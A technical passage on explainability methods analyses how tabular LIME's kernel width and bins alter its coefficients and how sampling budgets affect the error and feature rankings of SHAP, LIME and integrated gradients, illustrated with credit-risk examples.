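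| Expected gradients, or interventional SHAP | How do this input's values account for the difference from the average output over a reference group? | Runs the model on combinations that may never occur |
| Conditional SHAP | How much does each known value change the output one would expect, given how features go together in the data? | Gives credit to unused features and needs a model of the data |
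| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | How does the expected output change if the tree's own branch counts stand in for the data? | Depends on the order of the splits |
| Undecided prediction (FRInGe) | What moves the model from indecision to this prediction? | Many inputs fit the reference, and the search settings select one |

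## The mathematics of kernel width and bins in tabular LIME

In LIME, the kernel width and bins determine what the explained input is compared with, much as a baseline or background dataset does in some other attribution methods. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for the coefficients that LIME's default implementation for tabular data approaches as the number of perturbed samples grows. The formula shows how these limiting values change when a user changes either setting.

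### The default algorithm

For a table of $d$ numerical features, the program works as follows:

1. It cuts each feature into $p = 4$ bins at the quartiles of the training data, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin.
2. For each perturbed sample, it picks one bin per feature at random, with equal chances and independently of the other features.
3. Inside each chosen bin, it draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. These values make up the perturbed sample $z$.
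4. It sets $z'_j$ to 1 if the sample's value for feature $j$ lies in the same bin as the explained input's value, and to 0 otherwise.
5. It runs the model on $z$ and gives the result the weight $\pi = \exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of features in a different bin and $\nu$ is the kernel width.
6. It fits a ridge regression of the outputs on the vectors $z'$ and returns the coefficients.

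LIME's Euclidean distance is therefore measured between vectors of ones and zeros, and its square is the number of mismatches, $m$. Suppose the age bins have boundaries at 27, 33 and 42, and the applicant is 41. A perturbed sample aged 43 and one aged 75 then each count as one mismatch.

The source code, copied on the Hugging Face site as *lime tabular*, differs from this description in small ways. The program picks each bin with probability equal to its frequency in the training data, and these frequencies can be unequal when a column has many repeated values. It keeps the explained input itself as the first sample. The option to centre the samples on the explained input has an effect only when discretization is off.

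The program draws each feature separately, so the perturbed samples do not preserve correlations in the data and can be as unrealistic as interventional SHAP's hybrid records.

### How local the default weights are

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$. A perturbed sample can differ from the explained input in at most $d$ bins, so the smallest possible weight is

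$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2 \times 0.75d}\right) = e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$$

The number of features cancels out, so the result holds for a table of any size. The LIME documentation and source code give a slightly different default width, $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also uses. With that width, the smallest weight is $e^{-8/9}$, or about 0.41. With either width, a sample that shares none of the applicant's bins gets at least two-fifths the weight of one that shares all of them.

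In practice the weights vary even less. With 16 features and the software's default width of 3, a perturbed sample differs from the applicant in 12 bins on average. About 86% of samples differ in 10 to 14 bins and have weights between 0.46 and 0.57. Only about 37 of the 5,000 samples share more than half of the applicant's bins.

There is another way to see how little the weights do. Each weight is a product with one factor per feature, so weighting the samples has the same effect, on average, as drawing the applicant's own bin more often. Instead of $1/p$, the chance of drawing it becomes

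$$q = \frac{1}{1 + (p-1)\,e^{-1/2\nu^2}}$$

For 16 features at the default width, this raises the chance from 25% to 26.1%, so the samples used for a "local" explanation are spread over almost the whole range of the training data.

### The target and its sample-size condition

Let $c = \frac{1}{p} + (1 - \frac{1}{p})e^{-1/2\nu^2}$, which is the average weight factor per feature. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

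$$\phi_j = c^{-d}\left\{\frac{p^2c^2}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi z'_j f(z)\big] - \frac{pc}{pc-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi f(z)\big]\right\}$$

where the expectations run over the random perturbed samples. Since $q = 1/(pc)$, the formula simplifies to

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_q\big[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[f(z) \mid z'_j = 0\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over samples that fall in each of the applicant's bins with chance $q$. In words, the coefficient is the model's average output when feature $j$ is in the applicant's bin, minus its average output when feature $j$ is in some other bin.

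The theorem requires the model's output to be bounded, which is nearly always true within the range of the training data. It doesn't cover inputs outside that range. It also assumes that all features are continuous and that the program keeps every feature in the regression and applies no ridge penalty. Omitting the penalty makes little difference at ordinary kernel widths. With 5,000 samples, the default penalty of 1 gave practically the same coefficients as no penalty, and only a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank them.

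The condition on the number of samples is far more demanding. To bring the whole list of coefficients within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target with probability $1 - \eta$, for a model whose output never exceeds $C$ in absolute value, the theorem asks for at least

$$n \geq \frac{2^{15}\,C^2 d^7 p^8 e^{2/\nu^2} \log(8d/\eta)}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, plus a second condition that is weaker in ordinary cases. For 16 features, default settings, an output between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, this comes to about $8 \times 10^{21}$. The default is 5,000.

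The bound is sufficient but not necessary. In experiments with 10 and 20 features, the average of 100 runs with 5,000 samples each closely matched the formula, both for linear models and for a Gaussian bump. The formula therefore approximates LIME's average output well, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a single run.

### What the kernel width changes

The kernel width has no effect on the target if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, with no interactions. The other features contribute the same amount to both averages in $\phi_j$, so their contributions cancel out. Within feature $j$, all the bins other than the applicant's have equal weight at any width.

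When they do, it can matter a great deal. Suppose that in a model of default risk, a loan in the top quartile adds 10 percentage points to the risk for people in the lowest income quartile, but subtracts 5 points for everyone else. The applicant has a large loan and a low income, so for this applicant the loan adds 10 points. LIME's coefficient for the loan is $10q - 5(1-q)$:

| Kernel width | Chance $q$ of the applicant's income bin | Coefficient of the loan, in points |
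|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | +10 |
| 0.5 | 71% | +5.7 |
| 1.06 (default for 2 columns) | 34% | +0.1 |
| 3 (default for 16 columns) | 26% | −1.1 |
| Very large | 25% | −1.25 |

The sign changes at a width of about 1.11. The default width grows with the number of columns, so adding 14 columns that the model doesn't use would turn the loan from a reason for the high risk into a reason against it. The unused columns correctly get a target of zero, as Garreau and von Luxburg proved.

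They also found a sign change in real data. They trained a kernel regression, a smooth nonlinear model, on the Wine dataset and plotted the coefficients of the first four features against the kernel width, using 100 runs of 1,000 perturbed samples each. The third feature's coefficient was negative at some widths and positive at others. They call this worrying because a user who sees only one width would trust the sign.

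As the kernel widens, all the weights approach 1 and the coefficient approaches

$$\phi_j \to \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\big]\Big)$$

With a very wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a feature reflects the difference between the model's average output in the applicant's bin and its overall average. In SHAP's terms, this is roughly what the feature adds to the empty coalition. SHAP also counts what the feature adds when some of the applicant's other values are in place, which LIME's coefficient leaves out at this kernel width.

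Garreau and von Luxburg state that every coefficient goes to zero as the kernel narrows, and their plots for the Wine data show this, but it doesn't follow from their formula. They also prove that the coefficients for a linear model do not depend on the kernel width, so those coefficients cannot shrink as the kernel narrows. In general, the formula's narrow-kernel limit for feature $j$ is the difference between the model's average output in the applicant's combination of bins and its average in the combinations that differ only in feature $j$. In the loan example, this limit is +10, which is correct.

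The ridge penalty probably causes the zeros. When the kernel is very narrow, almost every sample has a weight near zero, so the penalty dominates the regression and pushes the coefficients to zero. More samples would fix this in principle, but with 16 features, only about one perturbed sample in 88 million matches the applicant in at least 15 bins, so the narrow-kernel limit is impractical to reach for most tables.

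### Whether to use a wide kernel

Garreau and von Luxburg advise using a large kernel width and consider the default satisfactory, because a wide kernel avoids the region where the coefficients vanish and because the sign changes seem to happen at smaller widths. Both are reasons to expect a stable answer, but in the loan example every width above 1.11 gives the wrong sign for this applicant.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME credits features that play no part in the decision being explained. Their model outputs $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ when a feature $x_6$ is zero or less, and $a_3x_3 + a_4x_4$ otherwise. They set $a_2 = 2$, $a_4 = 5$ and the other two coefficients to zero, and report that LIME gave nonzero scores to $x_1$ and $x_3$ for inputs with a negative $x_6$. But with those coefficients the model never uses $x_1$ or $x_3$, so the target score for each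 is zero and the nonzero scores were probably sampling noise.

The argument does hold for $x_4$. Suppose the six features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the input being explained has a negative $x_6$ and top-quartile values of $x_2$ and $x_4$. At the default width, the formula gives 1.04 for $x_2$ and 2.40 for $x_4$, even though small changes in $x_4$ have no effect on the output near this input. A width of 0.5 corrects the order, giving 1.61 for $x_2$ and 0.96 for $x_4$. But the weights are then so uneven that 5,000 samples provide about as much information as 53 equally weighted ones.

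Amoukou and Brunel also tested the kernel width on a 20-column version of German Credit. They trained a random forest and explained its predictions for the held-out records at two widths, the median distance between records and half that distance. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign between the two widths. The width itself probably did not cause most of these changes. If they standardised the columns, the median distance would be about 6.3, and with four bins per feature, halving it would raise $q$ only from 25.2% to 25.9%. If they didn't, the distances would be much larger and both kernels nearly flat. Sampling noise could explain many of the sign changes, because a coefficient near zero can change sign between two runs at the same width.

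*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) gives more direct evidence against wide kernels. In its simulation, the importance of some features depended on the value of another, and smaller kernel widths recovered this dependence more clearly. The paper adds that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted when the true structure is unknown, as it usually is. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* shows results at the default width for two datasets. On both, LIME's surrogate model fitted the original model less well near the explained input than a variant called HF-LIME did.

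Sarpong and Commey call locality a modelling assumption about which perturbations should represent nearby alternatives. When the features hardly interact, the kernel width makes little difference, so a wide kernel is safe. When they interact strongly, an explanation from a wide kernel describes how the model treats people in general, which may differ from how it treated this applicant. Narrowing the kernel solves this problem only for tables with few columns.

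### How the number of bins can cancel a coefficient

For a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$ on feature $j$, the formula becomes

$$\phi_j = \beta_j \times \big(\text{mean of the applicant's bin} - \text{average of the other bins' means}\big)$$

where each mean is the average value that the program draws in that bin. The multiplier doesn't involve the kernel width or the model. It depends only on the bins and on which one the applicant falls into, and it can be zero.

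If a feature's training data are uniform between −10 and 10, four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An applicant with a value of 1 is in the third bin, and the other three average $-2.5/3$, so the multiplier is $2.5 + 2.5/3 = 10/3$. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the same applicant is in the middle bin. Its mean is 0 and the other four also average 0, so the multiplier is 0 and the feature gets no weight in the explanation, however large its coefficient in the model.

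| Number of bins | Applicant's bin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| 3 | −3.3 to 3.3 | 0 |
| 4 (default) | 0 to 5 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 to 3.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1.11 |
| 11 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 2 |

Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear model of ten features, using 5,000 perturbed samples per run. Increasing the number of bins from four to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero. As the bins get finer, the multiplier approaches the applicant's value minus the mean, which is 1 here. Interventional SHAP gives the same answer for a linear model.

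LIME's built-in choices include quartiles and deciles, so a user would have to write a custom discretizer to get five bins. But the default four bins can also make a coefficient zero if the data are skewed. Suppose the average incomes in the four quartiles are \$20,000, \$35,000, \$55,000 and \$110,000. The first, second and fourth average \$55,000, the same as the third, so everyone in the third quartile gets a coefficient of zero for income. SHAP similarly gives income a value of zero at the mean, but in a linear model this affects only people who earn almost exactly \$55,000, while the problem in LIME affects a quarter of the applicants.

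### Same bins, same explanation

The program uses the explained input only to find its bins. Two applicants who share all their bins therefore have the same target, and their explanations differ only by sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on the Wine data by drawing a second input from the same bins, and the two sets of explanations were indistinguishable.

This makes explanations stable within a bin and unstable at its edges. In the uniform example with four bins, the multipliers are −10, −3.33, 3.33 and 10. The coefficient stays the same when an applicant's value rises from 0.1 to 4.9, but triples when the value rises further to 5.1. Its sign reverses between −0.1 and 0.1. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that nearly identical inputs can get very different LIME explanations.

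The surrogate model also can't match the original model at every input, because it makes one prediction for everyone with the same bins, while the original model's output usually varies among them. So LIME's coefficients and intercept need not add up to the output being explained, and LIME has no counterpart to the completeness check for integrated gradients.

Finer bins reduce these problems but leave fewer samples in each bin. With ten bins, about 500 of the 5,000 perturbed samples share the applicant's bin for any one feature. The sample size required by the condition grows with the eighth power of the number of bins.

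### Tree models

Bins cause particular trouble with decision trees, because a tree's output can change abruptly in the middle of a bin. Suppose a tree rejects everyone under 38 and accepts everyone else, and the age bins again meet at 27, 33 and 42. A rejected applicant of 35 and an accepted applicant of 41 are in the same bin, so LIME gives them the same explanation. If half the ages drawn in that bin are below 38, the average rejection rate is 1/2 there and 2/3 over the other three bins (1, 1 and 0). The coefficient of age is the difference, −1/6. Its negative sign means that the 35-year-old's age counted against rejection, although age was the only reason the tree rejected them. Changing the kernel width wouldn't fix this, because the tree uses only one feature.

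Garreau and von Luxburg describe a different artifact, which arises when an input shares a bin with a distant region where the output is high. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both debt and credit use are in the top quartile, and 0 otherwise. An applicant with top-quartile debt but very low credit use gets an output of 0, and changing debt alone would not alter it. But with a very wide kernel, LIME gives debt a coefficient of +0.25, because a quarter of the samples with top-quartile debt also have top-quartile credit use. An applicant in the top quartile for both gets the same coefficient for debt.

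Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a regression tree trained on a function of two features with a single bump. For two inputs far from the bump, where the tree's output is flat, the first feature still had a high coefficient because the inputs were aligned with the bump along that feature. The effect extends to random forests, since the target for a sum of models is the sum of their targets. They expect it to be less visible in tables with many features, where such alignments are rarer.

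### Weights based on actual distances

As a possible remedy, they suggest weights that depend on the actual values and not just on whether the bins match. But Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had already studied such weights in *Explaining the Explainer*, their earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, and found a different problem. The kernel width can then cancel a coefficient even in a linear model.

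The simplified version weights each sample by its Euclidean distance from the explained input. It also draws every feature from a single normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and uses that distribution's quartiles as bins. After weighting, the samples for feature $j$ are centred on

$$\tilde\mu_j = \frac{\nu^2\mu_j + \sigma^2 x_j}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which lies between the overall mean and the explained value $x_j$ and moves as the kernel width changes. If the centre lands exactly on the midpoint of the explained value's bin, the values inside the bin have the same average as those outside it. Being in the bin then carries no information about whether the value is high or low, and the coefficient is zero. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 0.5 lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67, and the coefficient vanishes at a width of about 0.69.

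One experiment used the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ with ten features, eight of them unused. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, $x_2$ disappeared from the explanation while $x_1$ kept a nonzero coefficient.

In LIME's default code, changing the kernel width does not change the coefficients that explain a linear model. The code gives every value in a mismatched bin the same weight, so the width cannot shift the average of the values outside the applicant's bin. Warnings that a badly chosen width can erase an important feature from a linear model's explanation are therefore correct for the simplified version of LIME but not for the default software, where the number of bins can erase the feature instead.

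### LIME without discretization

Turning discretization off removes the bins and the problems they cause. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, without discretization, LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients as the number of samples grows, provided the perturbed samples are drawn around the explained input. This holds at any kernel width because a linear regression can fit a linear model exactly.

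The coefficients are now slopes, however, and for a linear model they are the same for every applicant. (The software standardises the columns first, so it reports each slope multiplied by the feature's standard deviation.) Applicants with low and high incomes both learn that a higher income lowers the predicted risk, but not whether their own income helped or hurt them.

When LIME is run without bins on a smooth nonlinear model, using independent, normally distributed samples, each coefficient approaches the average gradient over the weighted samples. Integrated gradients also averages the gradient, but along a line. The kernel width helps set how widely LIME's weighted samples are spread.

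At the default settings, the weighted samples are widely spread and centred near the training mean rather than on the applicant. The program draws samples around that mean, so the formula for $\tilde\mu_j$ applies here too. With 16 numerical columns, the default kernel width is 3 standard deviations, which puts the centre of the weighted samples only a tenth of the way from the mean to the explained input. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations above average gets an explanation centred on an income 0.2 standard deviations above average. Setting `sample_around_instance` to true moves the centre to the applicant, but the default kernel reduces the spread of the samples only from 1 standard deviation to 0.95. Anyone who turns off discretization to get a local explanation therefore has to change both the centre and the kernel width.

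## The mathematics of sampling error and computing budgets

The choice of baseline, kernel width and bins changes the quantity being estimated, while the error $e$ comes from stopping after a finite number of steps or samples. A larger computing budget reduces this error, but how much more computation is needed for a given gain in accuracy depends on where the error comes from.

| Source of error | Size of the error | Cost | Increase needed to halve the error |
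|---|---|---|---|
| Integration steps in integrated gradients | Falls as 1/steps if the gradient jumps, faster if it is smooth | One gradient per step | 2 times |
| $m$ coalitions in SHAP | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ | $m$ × background records | 4 times |
| $K$ background records | Falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ | $K$ × coalitions | 4 times |
| $N$ perturbed samples in LIME | Falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ | $N$ model runs | 4 times |

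The square roots come from averaging. An average of $N$ independent draws has the standard deviation of a single draw divided by $\sqrt{N}$.

### Why small errors reorder features

Suppose two features have targets 0.02 apart, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between the two estimates then has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.028$. The features come out in the wrong order whenever this difference is negative, which has probability

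$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.028}\right) \approx 24\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Four times the budget halves both errors and cuts $p$ to about 8%. Two runs disagree about the order if exactly one of them gets it wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 36% at the original budget and just under 15% at the larger one.

The chance of a swap depends only on how the error compares with the gap between the two attributions, so an error of 0.02 can matter even when the leading attribution is 0.4. Getting the order wrong in only 1% of runs would take about 11 times the original budget for a gap of 0.02, and about 1,100 times for a gap of 0.002. If the attributions are exactly tied, either order is equally likely at any budget.

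The errors in a real explanation are not quite independent. For example, SHAP's attributions have a fixed sum, so an overestimate of one feature tends to come with underestimates of others. With 16 features and errors of equal size, this dependence raises the chance of a swap from 24% to only 25%.

### Integration steps and the completeness gap

Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline has no random error, but too few steps can still make it rank features in the wrong order. The completeness gap won't always reveal this, because it measures the sum of the errors, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

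For the model $1.2\min(x_1, 1) + \max(x_2 - 1, 0)$ at the input (2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the exact attributions are 1.2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The first feature affects the output only below 1, and the second only above 1. With three equally spaced points, where both features equal 2/3, 4/3 and 2, the slope is nonzero for $x_1$ at one point and for $x_2$ at two, so the program returns 0.8 and 1.33. These estimates rank the features in the wrong order, but their sum is 2.13, which is 3% below the exact total of 2.2 and within the 5% error that Sundararajan and colleagues reported as typical of a sufficient number of steps.

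A large gap therefore proves that the approximation is poor, but a poor approximation can also have a small gap. A better check is to double the number of steps and see whether any individual attribution changes. In this example, 51 steps give attributions of 1.18 and 1.02, which are in the right order and close to the exact values.

The errors here are inversely proportional to the number of steps because the gradient jumps at 1. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero up to a threshold and rise linearly after it, have such jumps all along the line. An integration rule with fixed points can locate a jump only to within about the distance between two neighboring points. Captum's Gauss-Legendre rule converges much faster on smooth models but loses most of that advantage when the gradient jumps. Extra steps are still practical, because 300 gradients take far less computation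 than a typical SHAP explanation.

The completeness check cannot show whether Kernel SHAP has sampled enough coalitions. The method's regression forces the attributions to add up to the required total, so they pass the check even when the program has sampled far too few.

### Sampling coalitions

Permutation SHAP, the simplest estimator to analyse, puts the features in a random order, switches them one by one from background values to the applicant's values, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. Each order passes through $d + 1$ coalitions and gives one sample of every feature's contribution. The attribution is the average over several orders, so its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

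Kernel SHAP uses every coalition to estimate every attribution, which is more efficient but harder to analyse. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the variance of a modified, unbiased version falls as $1/m$. For the original, they observed the same rate without proving it and found the bias negligible. On German Credit, the unbiased version needed over a thousand times as many coalitions as the original for the same accuracy. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) bounds the part of the original's error that does not follow the $1/m$ rate, and finds that on the order of $d \log^4 d$ coalitions are enough to make that part negligible.

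Covert and Lee also proposed a stopping rule. The program estimates each attribution's standard deviation as it runs, and stops when the largest is below a fraction $t$, such as 1%, of the range between the highest and lowest attributions. Because the variance falls as $1/m$, an early estimate also gives a forecast of the total number of samples:

$$\hat N = \frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i \sigma_i}{\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i}\right)^2$$

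where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation contributed by a single sample. The rule controls the size of the errors but not the ranking. If two features are separated by 1% of the range and both have the largest error that the rule allows, they are in the position of the two features above and swap in about 24% of runs.

#### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee's most useful improvement was to evaluate each coalition of features together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Without this pairing, Kernel SHAP needed 13.7 times as many samples on German Credit and about nine times as many on average over four datasets.

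Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works. Any value function splits into an odd and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}$$

where $\bar S$ is the complement of $S$. The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. Whatever feature $i$ adds to it by joining $S$, the feature takes away again by joining the coalition of everything outside $S$ except itself, and the Shapley formula gives the two cases equal weight. With paired samples, the regression fits the two parts separately, so fluctuations in the even part no longer disturb the estimate.

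*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing coalitions makes Kernel SHAP more precise and that the paired estimates are approximately normal in large samples. Fumagalli and colleagues caution that pairing isn't guaranteed to help in every case, because it leaves only half as many independent samples, although it always helped in their own tests. The SHAP library already pairs coalitions, so its users get most of this benefit by default.

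#### Leverage score sampling

Kernel SHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, which favours very small and very large ones. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, argue that this is only a heuristic. Regression theory suggests sampling the rows, one per coalition, by their leverage scores, which measure how hard it is to recover a row's information from the other rows. Computing these scores directly would require listing all $2^d$ coalitions, but Musco and Witter proved that the score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. The program can therefore pick a size from 1 to $d - 1$ uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 16 features, coalitions of size 1 or 15 make up 13% of the draws, compared with 32% under Kernel SHAP's weights.

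They proved that about $d \log d + d/\varepsilon$ coalitions, up to constants, are enough to give

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \leq \varepsilon\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

with a fixed probability. Here $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive function fits the coalition values, so strong interactions make the attributions harder to estimate. Since $\varepsilon$ bounds the squared error, halving the error itself still takes about four times as many coalitions when $\varepsilon$ is small.

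Musco and Witter tested the method on tree models for eight datasets, where exact values were available. The squared error was about 50% lower on average than with the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP, roughly the same reduction as doubling the budget would give. Pairing alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more. *Adalina* (2026) also suggests that leverage sampling doesn't improve the rate. It proves that, for the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, $d \log d/\varepsilon^2$ coalitions, up to constants, are enough under either sampling scheme, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error itself.

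These guarantees are much more realistic than the one for tabular LIME. For 16 features, an error of 0.1, a probability of 95% and coalition values between −1 and 1, the *Adalina* bound for Kernel SHAP's own weights is about 131,000 coalitions. Only 65,536 exist, so evaluating all of them would take less computation. The bound becomes useful for wider tables, such as one with 60 features, where it is about 725,000 out of more than $10^{18}$ coalitions.

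#### Estimators that model interactions

The strongest recent estimators fit a more flexible model than a linear one to the coalition values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to Kernel SHAP's regression and gets more accurate estimates than either Kernel SHAP or permutation sampling, but the number of possible products grows quickly with the number of features. RegressionMSR (2025) fits boosted decision trees to the coalition values, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and then corrects them using the trees' errors on the sampled coalitions. Without this correction, the error from any misfit between the trees and the real value function would remain however many coalitions were sampled.

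Fumagalli and colleagues combine these ideas in OddSHAP. It samples paired coalitions, uses boosted trees to find the interactions that matter most, then runs a regression on only the odd ones. The table gives mean squared errors for a language model and two tree models, with about 100 coalitions per feature. The last column gives the average rank among 11 estimators over all the tests, where lower is better.

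| Estimator | Film reviews (14 features) | Cancer (30) | Health survey (79) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Kernel SHAP | 0.00075 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 7.75 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 1.50 |

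On the health survey, OddSHAP's squared error is about a tenth of Leverage SHAP's, so Leverage SHAP would need roughly ten times as many coalitions to match it. No estimator is the most accurate on every task. FFD-RD, a fixed design which assumes that no five or more features interact, beat OddSHAP on the cancer data but did far worse on the language model. OddSHAP also needs more than ten coalitions per feature before it can model any interactions, and its own running time grows with the cube of the budget.

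### Sampling the background dataset

Better coalition sampling does not reduce the error from sampling the background dataset. If the aim is to explain a decision relative to the whole training set, using a random sample of $K$ records adds an error that falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb of 100 records for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 for 1%.

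The number of model runs per explanation is the number of coalitions times the number of background records. For a model with 16 features, Kernel SHAP's default number of coalitions and 100 background records require about 208,000 runs per explanation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU to explain 9,000 credit records with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background records each, about 920 million runs in total. Halving the sampling errors from both coalitions and background records takes four times as many of each, and therefore 16 times as many runs.

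Drawing a new background record for every sampled coalition can avoid this, because each sample needs a single model run. Halving the total error then takes only four times as many runs. Expected gradients similarly draws a baseline and a position on the line together.

Baniecki and colleagues instead choose the records more carefully, in a procedure called compress then explain. It uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small subset of the data whose distribution stays close to that of the full set. Closeness is measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average on the subset and its average on the full set, across a certain class of smooth functions. They proved that replacing the full data with the subset changes the value of a coalition by at most this discrepancy times a bound on the model's output. This is a worst-case guarantee,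 so the practical gain has to be measured in experiments.

They compared the procedure with random sampling on neural networks for five datasets, using explanations computed with the full validation data as the reference. Kernel SHAP's error fell by 39% on both credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. Under the square-root law, a random sample would need about 2.7 times as many records to reach the same error, which agrees with their overall estimate of two to three times. Compressing 20,000 records to 128 took less than a second. For a user who wants explanations relative to the full data, the procedure therefore reduces error with very little extra computing time, although Hwang and colleagues still found that the top features changed between runs.

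A k-means summary is even more repeatable, giving nearly the same answer every time, but it is less accurate for this purpose because it estimates a different target. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared top-three lists from each method with lists computed from the full training data. The difference exceeded their threshold for random reshuffling in 89% of comparisons with k-means centres, 16% with compress then explain and 6% with plain random samples.

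### Perturbed samples in LIME

For tabular LIME at the default kernel width, the weights are nearly equal, and a coefficient is roughly the difference between two averages. Its standard error is therefore about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N q (1 - q)}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the surrogate model leaves unexplained, and $q$ is the chance of drawing the applicant's own bin, about 26% for 16 features. If $s$ is 0.3, the error is about 0.02 with 1,000 perturbed samples and 0.01 with the default 5,000. These are the two error levels in the swap example, so coefficients 0.02 apart would still swap in about 8% of runs at the default budget.

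In the theoretical bounds of *GLIME* (2023) and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), as in the tabular theorem, the required number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the other factors differ. In *GLIME*, each extra feature multiplies the requirement by more than 16. The bound for images contains the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default image width of 0.25. These two bounds are too large to use for choosing a budget.

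#### S-LIME's stopping rule

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the data determine the budget. Their method applies when LIME selects its top features with LASSO, which adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate model has not yet explained. At each step, the program compares the two best candidates, whose correlation scores are $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$. It accepts the leader only if

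$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s_c^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of perturbed samples so far, $s_c^2$ is the variance of the difference for a single sample, and $z_\alpha$ is a normal critical value, 1.645 at the 5% level. The factor of 2 is there because the test asks whether a repeat run would choose the same feature, and both runs contain noise.

If the test fails, the program increases the number of samples to

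$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

where $z$ is the observed difference divided by the square root in the test, and starts again. With 1,000 samples and $z = 1$, it would ask for about 2,700. The user also sets a maximum, since two equally important features could otherwise keep the program running forever.

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with a random forest as the model. They measured agreement between two runs' top-five sets as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. Average agreement was 0.59 for LIME and 0.85 for S-LIME. For the top feature alone, it was 0.61 for LIME and 1 for S-LIME. But LIME had 1,000 samples while S-LIME could use up to 10,000, so much of the gain probably came from the extra samples. S-LIME adds a reason to stop at a particular number of samples. Its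 confidence level applies to each choice separately, so with five independent borderline choices at the 5% level, at least one could change in up to about 23% of repeat runs.

#### Choosing the perturbed samples

Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, try to get more information from each model run. They study LIME without discretization on regression tasks, and object that it wastes runs on distant samples with almost no weight. Instead of sampling purely at random, they use D-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurement points to minimize the volume of the confidence region for the coefficients. They report that this significantly reduces the number of model runs.

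How much experimental design can save depends on the kernel width. With 16 features and samples centred on the explained input, 5,000 samples at the default width of 3 carry about as much information as 4,600 equally weighted ones, so little is wasted. At a width of 1 they are equivalent to about 500, and at 0.5 to fewer than two. Experimental design can therefore help most with narrow kernels, where random sampling is unworkable for a table of this size.

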